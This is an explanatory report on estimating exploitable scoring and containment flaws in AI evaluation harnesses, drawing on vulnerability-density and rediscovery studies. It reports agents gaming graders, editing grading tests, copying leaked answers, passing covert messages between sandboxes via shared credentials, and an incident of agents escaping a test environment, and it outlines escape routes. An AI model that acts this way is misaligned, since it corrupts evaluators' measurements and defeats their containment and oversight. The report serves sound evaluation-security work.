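# Estimating how many exploitable flaws an AI evaluation harness is likely to contain

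## What an evaluation harness is and what counts as an exploitable flaw

An evaluation harness is the software that tests an AI agent. An agent here is a language model with tools. It can run commands, edit files or browse the web, then look at the result and choose its next step. The harness gives the agent a task, confines its actions to an isolated computer and grades its work. AI companies report the scores when they release a model, and government institutes use the same kind of test to find out whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems.

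Harnesses contain mistakes, as all software does. A few of those mistakes let an agent get credit it has not earned, or access computers that its testers meant to keep off limits. The number of such flaws has to be estimated, because it includes flaws nobody has found. Any estimate has to define what counts as one flaw, because writers in this field use the word in at least four senses, and the totals for the same software can differ by a factor of ten.

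### One evaluation from task to score

In a common kind of coding test, the agent has to repair a bug that a user of an open-source library has reported. The task data consist of the bug report, a copy of the code from before the repair, a set of tests that the repaired code must pass, and often a reference solution, which the agent must not see. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution for every task because it proves that the task is solvable and that the grading works.

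A program, here called the agent runner, starts the attempt. Anthropic calls it an "agent harness" or "scaffold", but "agent harness" is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness around it. The runner passes the bug report to the model, then runs each command the model issues and returns the output until the model submits its work or runs out of time.

The commands run in a sandbox, which is either a container (a walled-off share of one computer's operating system) or a virtual machine (a whole simulated computer). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The runner can run outside the sandbox, as it does in Inspect, the open-source testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect's runner sends commands into the sandbox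 from outside. AISI still expects that sandboxed agents may one day try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox.

Repairing software usually means installing other software, so a completely sealed sandbox is often useless. The network boundary is the set of controls that determines what the sandbox can contact. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which the company's agents got out of a test environment, describes a typical middle ground between a sealed sandbox and open internet access. The containers fetched packages from a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software packages, instead of the public internet. Some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. Flaws in the mirror software count toward the total because the agent can interact with it, even though another company wrote it and few people would think of it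 as part of a test.

When the agent finishes, the grader decides whether it completed the task. Here the grader is code that runs the tests; for essays or conversations it may be a second language model. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of the attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so a good grader checks the database. The logs keep the transcript and the grader's output. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handoff of the submission, grading, collection of the score, and the release of logs and feedback. Logs are an easily overlooked source of flaws, because a later attempt may read what an earlier one left in them.

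### Trust boundaries, zero-days and CVE records

A trust boundary is a point where something the agent controls enters a part of the system the evaluators rely on. In their threat model, Zheng and colleagues treat the agent, its workspace and any code it runs as untrusted, and the host computer and container software as trusted. The submission crosses a boundary on its way to the grader, and so does every request to the package mirror.

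Some harnesses put the boundary in a bad place. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in SWE-bench, a widely used set of bug-repair tasks like the one above. SWE-bench runs its tests inside a container that the agent's submission has already changed, and the evaluator accepts the results as correct.

Flaws in widely used components often have a public record. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a standard number and a short entry. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no publicly released fix. NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* refers instead to a previously unknown vulnerability.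 The two definitions usually cover the same flaws, though a supplier can know about a flaw for weeks before releasing a fix.

Counting CVE records is a poor way to estimate how many exploitable flaws a harness contains. Container software and package mirrors may have many records, but a grader that a team recently wrote for its own use will normally have none, however bad it is, because no outsider has examined it and the team hasn't disclosed any flaws.

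### Scoring flaws and containment flaws

A scoring flaw lets an agent get credit without doing the task as intended. A containment flaw lets an agent reach systems or data outside its sandbox.

For the first definition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes by what the evaluator intended. It does not consider whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was cheating, because an agent that takes a shortcut unknowingly distorts the measurement just as much as one that cheats knowingly.

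NIST's account of why automatic graders must resist gaming starts from the fact that a grader can only check a stand-in for what the evaluator wants. For example, if the evaluator wants a bug repaired, the grader checks that certain tests pass. The difference is small for a model that can only write an answer, but an agent that can execute code or search the internet has far more ways to pass the check without doing what the evaluator wants. The grader therefore has to capture the evaluator's intent and also withstand an agent that may be looking for loopholes. NIST cites an experiment in which the company Scale AI blocked its models' access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and performance dropped by about 15%.

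CAISI, the centre within NIST that evaluates AI models, divides the problems it found in its own logs into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets information it should not have. For example, CAISI accidentally left one solution to Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in a configuration file that agents could open. In grader gaming, the agent passes the check without doing the task as intended. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit a particular known vulnerability and prove it by causing a specified effect on a target server, but several models caused the effect without using that vulnerability.

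A single weakness can be both a containment flaw and a scoring flaw, as when an agent gets online from a sandbox that should have no internet access and finds the answers. If the evaluators had left internet access open on purpose, as CAISI once did so that agents could install packages, the weakness would be only a scoring flaw.

### Four things to count

A defect is any mistake in the harness, whatever its effect. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to break a security rule or obtain false credit. A reachable flaw is one the agent itself can trigger from the position and with the permissions the harness gives it. A complete path is an unbroken sequence of steps from the agent to a forbidden result, using one or more flaws.

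The totals can differ widely. Suppose the builders of a harness could list every mistake in it, and the list had twenty entries.

| Entry on the list | Defects | Vulnerabilities | Reachable flaws | Complete paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned reports, slow restarts, a test that rejects some correct answers, and similar | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak password on a staff page that the sandbox cannot contact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
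| Known bug in the driver for a device that the virtual machine does not have | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader copies the expected answers into its log | 1 | 1 | 1 | none alone |
| Sandbox can read the logs of earlier runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, with the entry above |
| Package mirror passes requests on to any internet address | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

All four totals are correct, and they can change independently. If somebody posts the benchmark's answers online, the open mirror's internet access becomes a path to false credit, giving the harness three complete paths without any change to its code. Closing the log folder to the sandbox removes a path but leaves the flaw in the grader.

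Real harnesses also have weaknesses that don't lead to a working exploit. CAISI found agents on SWE-bench Verified (a checked subset of SWE-bench) editing the tests that would grade them. The test files were writable, but the scoring system restores them before grading, so the edits never worked. Failed attempts like these were much more common in CAISI's logs than successful ones.

Anyone who borrows a figure from ordinary software engineering therefore has to check what it counts. Figures per thousand lines of code normally count defects or vulnerabilities. The last two columns are the relevant ones for an agent's chances of cheating or escaping.

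### Hard cases

Some graders reject correct work. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place. An agent can write a correct script and still fail. This defect makes the score wrong, but it gives the agent no undeserved credit, so it is not a scoring flaw. Similarly, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure. An estimate of exploitable flaws leaves such errors out, even though someone correcting the score would want to know about them.

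A feature can also be exploitable when it works as designed. LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012), in *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, treat this as a separate category called feature misuse, in which the designer trusted users to behave in a way that an attacker does not. In one example from OpenAI's report, the company had given its agents shared credentials for the package mirror so that they could install software, and the agents used those credentials to leave one another messages "without exploiting a vulnerability". This is a containment flaw by the definitions used here, because information travelled between sandboxes that should have been separate, but a search for coding errors could have missed it.

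Misconfiguration is harder to classify, because the authorities draw the line according to who chose the setting. Under the CVE Program's rules, an insecure default should normally count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes should not. This distinction suits a product catalogue, which has to establish which supplier must fix a problem. In a harness both count, because an agent gains the same access whether the supplier or the evaluator chose the insecure setting. AISI's own test of sandbox escapes, SandboxEscapeBench, also includes misconfigurations. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, the test's 18 scenarios cover over-privileged containers and writable host folders as well as documented bugs in the operating system kernel.

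LeMay and colleagues argue that a system may at some moment have no known coding flaws, but that configuration issues and misusable features are always present, because every feature rests on some assumption about trust and most settings trade security against usefulness. If they are right, an estimate of zero vulnerabilities is never credible for a working harness, though an estimate of zero complete paths might be.

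Some weaknesses do harm only in combination, like the verbose log and the readable folder in the table. The CVE Program's rules don't settle whether to count these as one vulnerability or two. They tell assigners to consider whether problems can be fixed independently, which these can, but also to treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability, which these arguably are. An auditor who merged the pair would report four vulnerabilities and two reachable flaws in the invented harness instead of five and three. The number of complete paths would still be two, which is a good reason to prefer complete paths as the final unit.

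Such combinations are not rare. Wang and colleagues warn that flaws that only enlarge the attack surface can combine into easy exploits. Zheng and colleagues examined 456 agent runs by hand and found 419 episodes of cheating or attempted cheating. In 110 of these episodes, the agent entered through one weakness and ended at another, and in 106 of those the two weaknesses belonged to different classes. The runs were selected from more than 31,000, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in general. But they do suggest that an auditor who judges each flaw separately will dismiss some that matter.

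### What the estimate is for

One use is deciding how far to trust a score. NIST treats this as a question of external validity, meaning whether a result will hold outside the test, and adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that stick to the intent of the instructions. A scoring path does more damage the more tasks it covers. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks. If only five tasks contain scoring paths, at least 65 of the passes are unaffected, and the result is still useful. If a single path works on every task, any of the 70 passes could have come from it. Wang and colleagues found that most flaws in the benchmarks they audited affected either one task or all of them.

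Even when a flaw can be exploited, an agent may not exploit it. Zheng and colleagues describe a data-matching task whose hidden answers were available online. One agent solved it honestly and another copied the answers, and both received full marks. The number of flaws indicates how wrong a score could be, but only the logs can show how wrong a particular score is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for reading logs because a pass or fail result discards this information. It also lists errors that make scores too low, such as refusals that the grader records as failures.

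The other use is deciding whether a sandbox suits a given agent. Averages help little here, because one complete path out of the sandbox is enough for an escape. AISI advises matching the sandbox to the model's capability and the stakes of the test. It considers separately which tools the model gets, how well the host computer is protected, and what the network allows. The reason, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, is that more advanced agents might find and exploit weaknesses that earlier ones could not. A sandbox with one obscure path out may be adequate for a weak model filling in spreadsheets, but it is a bad choice for running a strong model on a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off.

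## Estimating flaws from the amount of code

Nobody can list every flaw in a harness. A common way to estimate how many flaws a program has is to multiply its length in lines, which anyone with access to the code can count, by the number of flaws per line found in other programs. However, published figures for flaws per line differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, largely because they count different things.

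### The basic estimate

Defect density is the number of defects in a program divided by its size, usually in thousands of lines of source code. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, 2005) similarly defines vulnerability density as V/S, where V is the number of vulnerabilities and S is the size. Since V is unknown for any real program, the paper divides the density into two parts. The known density counts only the vulnerabilities found so far. The residual density, which an evaluator would most like to know, counts those not yet found.

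A harness needs a separate estimate for each component, because a grader that one team wrote last month and an operating system that thousands of people have searched for years will not have the same density. The expected number of reachable flaws is

N = Σ (Lᵢ × dᵢ × rᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the length of component i in thousands of lines, dᵢ is its vulnerability density, and rᵢ is the share of its vulnerabilities that are reachable. Suppose a grader has 4,000 lines and 0.5 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and the agent can reach half of them. The grader contributes one reachable flaw. A package mirror with 400,000 lines, 0.05 vulnerabilities per thousand lines and a reachable share of a tenth contributes two, so N is three. The line counts in such a calculation are facts, but the densities and reachable shares usually come from other software or from guesswork.

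### What the published densities count

Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives the most familiar range, about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software, which Bugayenko quotes in the lecture *Defects Density*. McConnell put Microsoft's software at 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines during in-house testing and 0.5 after release. Course slides from Colorado State University give a typical range of 0.1 to 16. All of these figures include defects that don't affect security.

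Published vulnerabilities are far rarer. Alhazmi and colleagues found between 0.0022 and 0.0112 per thousand lines of code in five versions of Windows, counting those known by January 2005. Two versions of Red Hat Linux had 0.0055 and 0.0069. *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (2010), by Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, reports 66 entries for Windows Vista in the US National Vulnerability Database as of April 2009. Vista has more than 40 million lines of code, so its density was at most 0.0017 per thousand lines.

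Studies of web applications report much higher numbers. Walden, Doyle and colleagues, in *Java vs. PHP* (2010), scanned fourteen open-source PHP applications with a static-analysis tool, which checks source code for insecure patterns without running it. The tool gave 6.02 warnings per thousand lines in 2008. Doyle and Walden, in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security* (2011), scanned the same applications with a newer version of the tool and found that the density fell from 28.12 warnings per thousand lines in 2006 to 19.96 in 2010.

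The table applies these densities to an imaginary program of 500,000 lines.

| Data | What it counts | Per thousand lines | In 500,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| McConnell, delivered software | All defects | 1 to 25 | 500 to 12,500 |
| Alhazmi and colleagues, Windows, January 2005 | Published vulnerabilities | 0.0022 to 0.0112 | 1 to 6 |
| Alhazmi and colleagues, Red Hat Linux | Published vulnerabilities | 0.0055 to 0.0069 | About 3 |
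| Zimmermann and colleagues, Windows Vista, April 2009 | Published vulnerabilities | 0.0017 | Fewer than 1 |
| Walden and colleagues, PHP applications, 2008 | Scanner warnings | 6.02 | About 3,000 |
| Doyle and Walden, PHP applications, 2010 | Scanner warnings | 19.96 | About 10,000 |

Much of this gap comes from how density was measured. Web applications probably are less secure than operating systems, but that can't explain a gap this large. For mid-2008, the newer version of the scanner gave the fourteen PHP applications a density of 28.38, nearly five times what the older version had given for about the same date. The newer version recognised 73 kinds of weakness instead of 13 and counted fewer lines as code.

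Warning density varies widely between projects, even when they are written in the same language and scanned with the same tool. In June 2010, the least affected of the fourteen applications had 2.7 warnings per thousand lines and the most affected had 206. Walden and colleagues also scanned eleven Java applications and found much more variation between projects than between languages. An evaluator can therefore infer little about a harness's warning density from its language alone.

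### The argument that an escape must exist

People often reason informally from code size to the conclusion that a sandbox must have a way out. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The harness and the software beneath it contain a great deal of code.
2. Code contains defects in rough proportion to its length.
3. A fairly stable share of defects are vulnerabilities.
4. The agent can reach some of those vulnerabilities.
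5. So at least one path out of the sandbox exists.

The first premise is usually true. Operating systems alone run to tens of millions of lines.

The number of flaws is only roughly proportional to the amount of code. Among Windows Vista's program files, Zimmermann and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.28 between lines of code and number of vulnerabilities, on a scale where 1 would mean that longer files always had more. Several studies in Bugayenko's lecture found that small modules have more defects per line than large ones. If that holds for harnesses, the number of flaws per line in a huge operating system will be too low an estimate for a collection of short grading scripts.

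In *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments* (2018), Llansó and McNeil put numbers on the first three premises. For an operating system of 50 million lines, they assumed 1 to 4.9 defects per thousand lines, depending on how disciplined the developers were, and treated 1% of defects as exploitable. This gave between 500 and 2,450 vulnerabilities. They took the number known at any time to be 86, the median number discovered per year in major operating systems, so at least 83% of the vulnerabilities would be unknown.

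Llansó and McNeil's method can be checked against Windows NT 4.0, for which they used the defect count from Alhazmi and colleagues. The formula gives 100 vulnerabilities in total, but Alhazmi and colleagues had already listed 179 known ones. The method's assumption that 1% of defects are vulnerabilities is its weak point. In the same data, the ratio of known vulnerabilities to known defects was 1.79% for NT, 0.27% for Windows 2000 and 5.63% for Red Hat Linux 6.2, and Llansó and McNeil mention a study of Firefox that found 15%. At 15%, their generic operating system would have 7,500 to 36,750 vulnerabilities. Llansó and McNeil wanted only to show that unknown vulnerabilities outnumber known ones, and they say the equation still needs independent validation.

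Inferring that a harness has at least one flaw also needs care, because N is an average. If flaws occur independently at a known rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N), which is 95% when N is 3 and 26% when N is 0.3. But the rate is unknown and differs between projects. Suppose half of all similar harnesses have an expected 0.1 reachable flaws and the other half have 5.9. The average is still 3, but a randomly chosen harness has a 55% chance of having at least one. Given how much the PHP applications varied, this is a serious objection to treating an average of a few flaws as near-proof that one exists.

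Nor is a reachable flaw always a complete path.

### Published counts are samples

Alhazmi and colleagues counted 88 vulnerabilities in Windows XP just over three years after it went on sale. Colorado State University (2006) put the count at 173 by June 2006. The density of known vulnerabilities had nearly doubled in 17 months because people kept searching. Alhazmi and colleagues had expected the number to rise, but the curve they fitted to XP's discoveries levelled off at 88, the number already known.

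The count for the older Red Hat Linux 6.2 hardly changed in the same period. A flat count may mean that few vulnerabilities remain, or that people have started searching the next version instead. Alhazmi and colleagues describe this shift in attention when a new release replaces an old one.

Massacci and Nguyen, in *Which is the Right Source for Vulnerability Studies?*, measured how many security bugs can be missing from a vendor's records. They found 253 security bugs in Firefox 2.0 using Mozilla's security advisories and bug database. They then traced each later repair back through the source history to the code it replaced, and found that 423 security bugs had affected that version, so the official records held about 60% of them. Once Mozilla stopped supporting Firefox 2.0, its developers had no reason to check whether newly discovered bugs also affected it.

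Massacci and Nguyen also review known problems with the National Vulnerability Database. It lists wrong affected versions, contains duplicates, and leaves out vulnerabilities that never received a CVE number. Doyle and Walden point out that the CVE guidelines also lower the count by combining several vulnerabilities of the same type in the same version into one entry.

Popularity probably distorts counts of reported flaws the most. Walden and colleagues found 494 CVE entries for their fourteen PHP applications and six for their eleven Java applications. Yet the scanner gave 42,581 warnings for the Java code in 2008 and 8,459 for the PHP code, or about 7,100 warnings per CVE entry for Java and 17 for PHP. Most of the PHP applications were far more widely used, so more people had reason to search them for flaws and report what they found. A harness that only a few research teams use is more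 like the Java applications.

### The reachable share

The literature on vulnerability density appears to contain no direct measurement of rᵢ for an agent in a sandbox. The nearest evidence comes from servers. The server system Windows NT 4.0 had about three times the vulnerability density of Windows 95 and 98. Alhazmi and colleagues suggest that a larger fraction of its code handled outside access, though they add that more thorough testing could also explain the difference. Windows 2000 added a lot of code to NT, much of which had no contact with the outside, and its density was less than half of NT's.

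If the first explanation is right, vulnerabilities are concentrated in the exposed code, partly because that is where attackers look. Multiplying the total number of known vulnerabilities by the share of lines that are exposed would then underestimate the number in the exposed code. For example, a package mirror might expose a twentieth of its code to agents and have half of its known vulnerabilities in that twentieth.

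The database entries for Vista record where an attacker must be to exploit each vulnerability. Zimmermann and colleagues found that attackers could exploit 46 of the 66 vulnerabilities remotely and one from a neighbouring network, while the other 19 required physical access to the machine. An agent doesn't quite fit any of these categories, because it can't touch the hardware but can run commands inside the sandbox, which a remote attacker normally can't do. An evaluator therefore has to work out from the harness's design what share of the flaws an agent could reach.

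### Scanner warnings and configuration errors

Scanners avoid the bias toward popular software because they treat all code alike, but their warnings range from serious vulnerabilities to untidy code. Doyle and Walden checked warnings by hand in two PHP applications and found that 18% were false. They did not try to exploit the other 82%, so the share that an attacker could use is unknown. They had about ten times as many warnings as reported vulnerabilities, but this ratio doesn't show how many vulnerabilities had gone unreported or how many warnings were harmless.

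Scanner warnings can include many minor problems. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the scanner CodeQL on code from public projects. The human-written code produced 13.56 alerts per thousand lines, of which only 0.52 were high-risk. About half of all alerts concerned unused variables or code that never runs.

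Scanners can also badly miscount a whole category of flaws. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reports that an early version of one search pattern mistook ordinary import statements for unsafe file paths, which inflated that category's count about 150-fold before he corrected it. A raw total from a new scanner deserves little trust until someone has read a sample of the warnings.

The formula does not cover configuration errors, because their number depends on settings, credentials and deployments, not on lines of code. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a packaging mistake in which one wrongly included file exposed the full source of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was about 512,000 lines. No estimate of flaws per line would have predicted this mistake, and halving the amount of code would not have made it less likely. The same is true of a solution left in a readable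 configuration file, or of shared credentials that let agents exchange messages.

A better estimate adds a separate term:

N = Σ (Lᵢ × dᵢ × rᵢ) + M

where M is the number of reachable misconfigurations and misusable features. Evaluators can estimate M only by going through the settings and permissions one by one. For a small harness built from well-tested components, M may well be larger than the rest of the sum.

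### Flaws in code that AI has written

AI now writes much of the code in tools of this kind. *VibeGuard* quotes Claude Code's development lead as saying that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to its codebase. Most of the densities above come from code that people wrote before 2011, so they may be too low for a modern harness.

Laboratory tests support the worry about model-written code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), seven models each answered 500 programming prompts. On average, 55.8% of the outputs contained a vulnerability, and the best model's rate was 48.4%. These figures are shares of short answers rather than flaws per line of code, and most of the models were old by the time of publication. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), vulnerable Python functions contained an average of 1.62 security issues when written by people and 1.75 to 2.10 when written by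 models. The difference was largest in Java.

In real projects, the difference mostly disappears. Mao and colleagues compared AI-generated code with older human code of similar length from the same projects. The AI code had fewer alerts (10.04 per thousand lines, compared with 13.56) and almost the same number of high-risk alerts (0.514, compared with 0.52). It had more high-risk alerts in C and JavaScript, and fewer in Python and Java. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers review and revise AI-generated code before keeping it, which would explain why the laboratory results differ.

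Kraishan reached a similar result for five coding agents. He compared their pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with human ones from late 2024 to July 2025 and found about the same density of suspicious security patterns. At least one such pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its requests were about eight times as long as the other groups', so each had more room for a suspicious line.

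Whether someone reviews the code seems to matter more than who wrote it. *SWE-chat* (2026) used the scanner Semgrep to compare code before and after each commit, or saved change. Human-only commits introduced 0.12 security findings per thousand lines, commits that people and agents wrote together introduced 0.15, and "vibe-coded" commits introduced 0.47. *VibeGuard* describes vibe coding as stating what the program should do, letting the AI write it and largely skipping reading the result. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the deployed applications it examined, and rated about two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities critical or high. These results are hard to convert to vulnerabilities per thousand lines without knowing how long the applications were.

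These studies should not be pooled. Per thousand lines of human code, one reports 13.56 alerts and another 0.12 findings. They differ more than a hundredfold, mainly because they use different tools and count different things. The ratios within each study are more useful, and they suggest leaving the density unchanged for AI-written code that someone has properly reviewed and multiplying it by about four for code that nobody has read. Research teams often write graders quickly and for their own use, so the higher figure may be right for graders.

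Both adjustments are based on code from earlier models. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, and those of Mao and colleagues end in December 2025. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) used files from February 2024 and found one weakness per 1,739 lines of Python from GitHub Copilot, or about 0.6 per thousand. Agents in late 2026 are much stronger programmers, and their code may contain fewer flaws per line. They also make it easy to write far more code, so the total number of flaws could rise even while the number per line falls.

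## How long flaws survive and how often they are found twice

The number of flaws per line in a program changes over time as people find and fix some flaws, rewrites remove others by accident, and new code adds more. Anyone who builds a sandbox on existing software needs to know how long its flaws tend to last and how likely one searcher is to find a flaw that another already knows about. Two studies from 2017 estimated that likelihood at about 6% and 13%. Reports from open-source projects in 2026 suggest that it is now much higher for flaws that AI can find.

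### A flaw's age and an exploit's life

A flaw's age in the code is the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of one or more flaws. An exploit's private life begins when somebody finds a flaw and keeps it secret, and ends when the flaw becomes public. If a programmer introduces a flaw in 2003, a private team finds it in 2007 and the vendor patches it in 2013, the flaw has lasted ten years, but the team could use it for only six.

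Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured the ages of vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects. The average was four years, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, with about two years for Chromium (the code behind the Chrome browser) and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. The gap may have as much to do with how hard people searched each project as with the code itself. The averages exclude flaws that nobody has found, and including the old ones would raise them.

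The date a flaw was introduced can also be uncertain, since the flaw may arise from several changes. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone et al.) investigates how and when developers' contributions introduce vulnerabilities.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* followed the operating system OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. It found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there when the study began, as had 61% of the lines of code in the latest version. A sandbox that runs on a mature operating system therefore probably inherits flaws that long predate the sandbox.

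Any new software can look free of flaws for a while. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined the time between a version's release and its fourth disclosed vulnerability, and calls this pattern the honeymoon effect. A private grader may look free of flaws indefinitely.

### RAND's study of private exploits

Private exploits are hard to study because their owners keep them secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a private research group's records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, most often for Microsoft products and Linux. They call the group BUSBY and consider its exploits fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

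Only 127 of the exploits had a known discovery date and a clear status, either still secret or found and published by someone else. Half of these stayed secret for at least 5.07 years. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. The usually quoted mean of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8) is less reliable. Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to extend the survival curve with a model that assumes a constant risk of discovery.

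An exploit that needs several flaws can no longer be used in secret once any one of them becomes public. Its lifetime is therefore closer to that of a complete path than to that of a single flaw, which may well last longer.

In 21 cases, a code revision removed a flaw that nobody had reported. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their own exploits stopped working this way. Thirteen other exploits were "immortal" because the vendor had stopped maintaining the product and would never issue a fix. A harness that depends on an abandoned library also won't receive fixes for that library's flaws.

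BUSBY held five exploits for hypervisors or virtual machines. Two had become public by the end of the study, one of them because BUSBY released it. BUSBY also knew of a sandbox escape in a Microsoft product whose code someone had copied into another company's product. Microsoft patched its version, but the flaw in the other product remained secret and usable. These are single cases, but they suggest that an absence of published escapes is weak evidence that a sandbox cannot be escaped.

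BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. They finished 71% within a month, though the slowest took 955 days. The data do not include the time they spent looking for flaws. People in the field told Ablon and Bogart that this search usually takes longer than building the exploit.

RAND's best-known figure is the collision rate, the share of a secret stock of exploits that other people find and publish within a given time. Ablon and Bogart divided the fourteen years into one-year windows, excluded the exploits already public at the start of each window, and measured the share of the rest that became public by its end. The median was 5.76%. With 90-day windows the median was 0.87%, and over the whole fourteen years the rate was about 40%.

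The yearly collision rate of 5.7% looks low beside the study's own survival results. A mean life of 6.9 years at constant risk implies that 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%, of exploits become public in the first year. The collision rate includes flaws that rewrites had removed and others of uncertain status, which lowers it, and the survival analysis leaves these out. The collision rate is also a median across years that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. For a stock like BUSBY's, a yearly chance between 6% and 13% is easier to defend than 5.7%.

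### How often two people report the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. When two people report the same flaw to a vendor, the vendor usually marks the second report as a duplicate or credits both finders. Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, almost all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two different parties had reported 340 of them (12.7%).

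They had already corrected their first estimate, from July 2017, that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities were rediscovered within a year. Later that month, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, or from one person reporting the same bug repeatedly. They also withdrew a claim about what the rates meant for the US National Security Agency's stock of vulnerabilities. A conference presentation by Herr, Ablon and colleagues gave interim figures, and the final ones followed in October.

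| Software | Interim figures, 2017 | Final figures, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 108 of 1,739 (6.2%) | 195 of 1,798 (10.8%) |
| Firefox | 81 of 473 (17.1%) | 66 of 472 (14.0%) |
| Android | 77 of 352 (21.9%) | 77 of 352 (21.9%) |
| OpenSSL | 2 of 85 (2.4%) | 2 of 57 (3.5%) |
| Total | 268 of 2,649 (10.1%) | 340 of 2,679 (12.7%) |

The Chrome rate rose by three quarters between the two counts, although the number of vulnerabilities hardly changed. The rate evidently depends as much on deciding which reports are duplicates as on collecting the reports.

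The time over which a duplicate could appear varied, although people often describe these rates as yearly. Once a vendor publishes a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count effectively stops. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project can publish a fix in as little as seven days. OpenSSL's low rate may therefore mean only that there was little time for a second report. The records were also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a famous OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's vulnerability page credits only one.

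Even so, second reports arrived within three months for 9.5% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2% of the Android ones, far above the 0.87% in RAND's 90-day windows. Much of the difference comes from who was searching. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported by any two parties, including people competing for the same bug bounties (payments that companies offer for reports of flaws). RAND compared one private team's stock of flaws with what the public found. That team, BUSBY, wanted flaws that would work in an operation and may have looked in places that bounty hunters ignored.

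The duplicate rate also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% of those one level down. If less severe flaws are usually easier to find, a sample of serious ones will underestimate the duplicate rate for vulnerabilities in general.

### Objections to the two studies

RAND's data are secret, so nobody else can check them. Its rediscovery rate runs from under 1% to 40% depending on the time window, and a longer window is bound to catch more discoveries. Ablon and Bogart make this point, and warn that anyone who leaves out the window can support almost any conclusion. Risk Based Security's objection that the range was hard to believe, made in a critique on the website of the security company Flashpoint, is therefore weak.

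Risk Based Security's doubts about dates are more serious. RAND knew when BUSBY found each flaw, but probably not when the second finder did. Someone else may have known about a flaw for months before it became public. Risk Based Security also argues that the 22-day figure applies only to exploits like BUSBY's, and that a list of 500 simple website flaws would give a median of one day.

Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, but the usual worry is that an adversary will find them and also keep them secret. RAND's figure could understate that risk because it misses secret discoveries, or overstate it if rival states look for different flaws.

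The security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) concluded that the data behind the first version of *Taking Stock* did not support the paper. Many Chrome duplicates came from fuzzers (programs that feed software junk input until it crashes), and often the same fuzzer had hit the same bug again. Nearly all the Android duplicates that the blog's writer checked involved one media library. In some cases a single CVE number covered several bugs, which made discoveries of different bugs look like discoveries of the same one.

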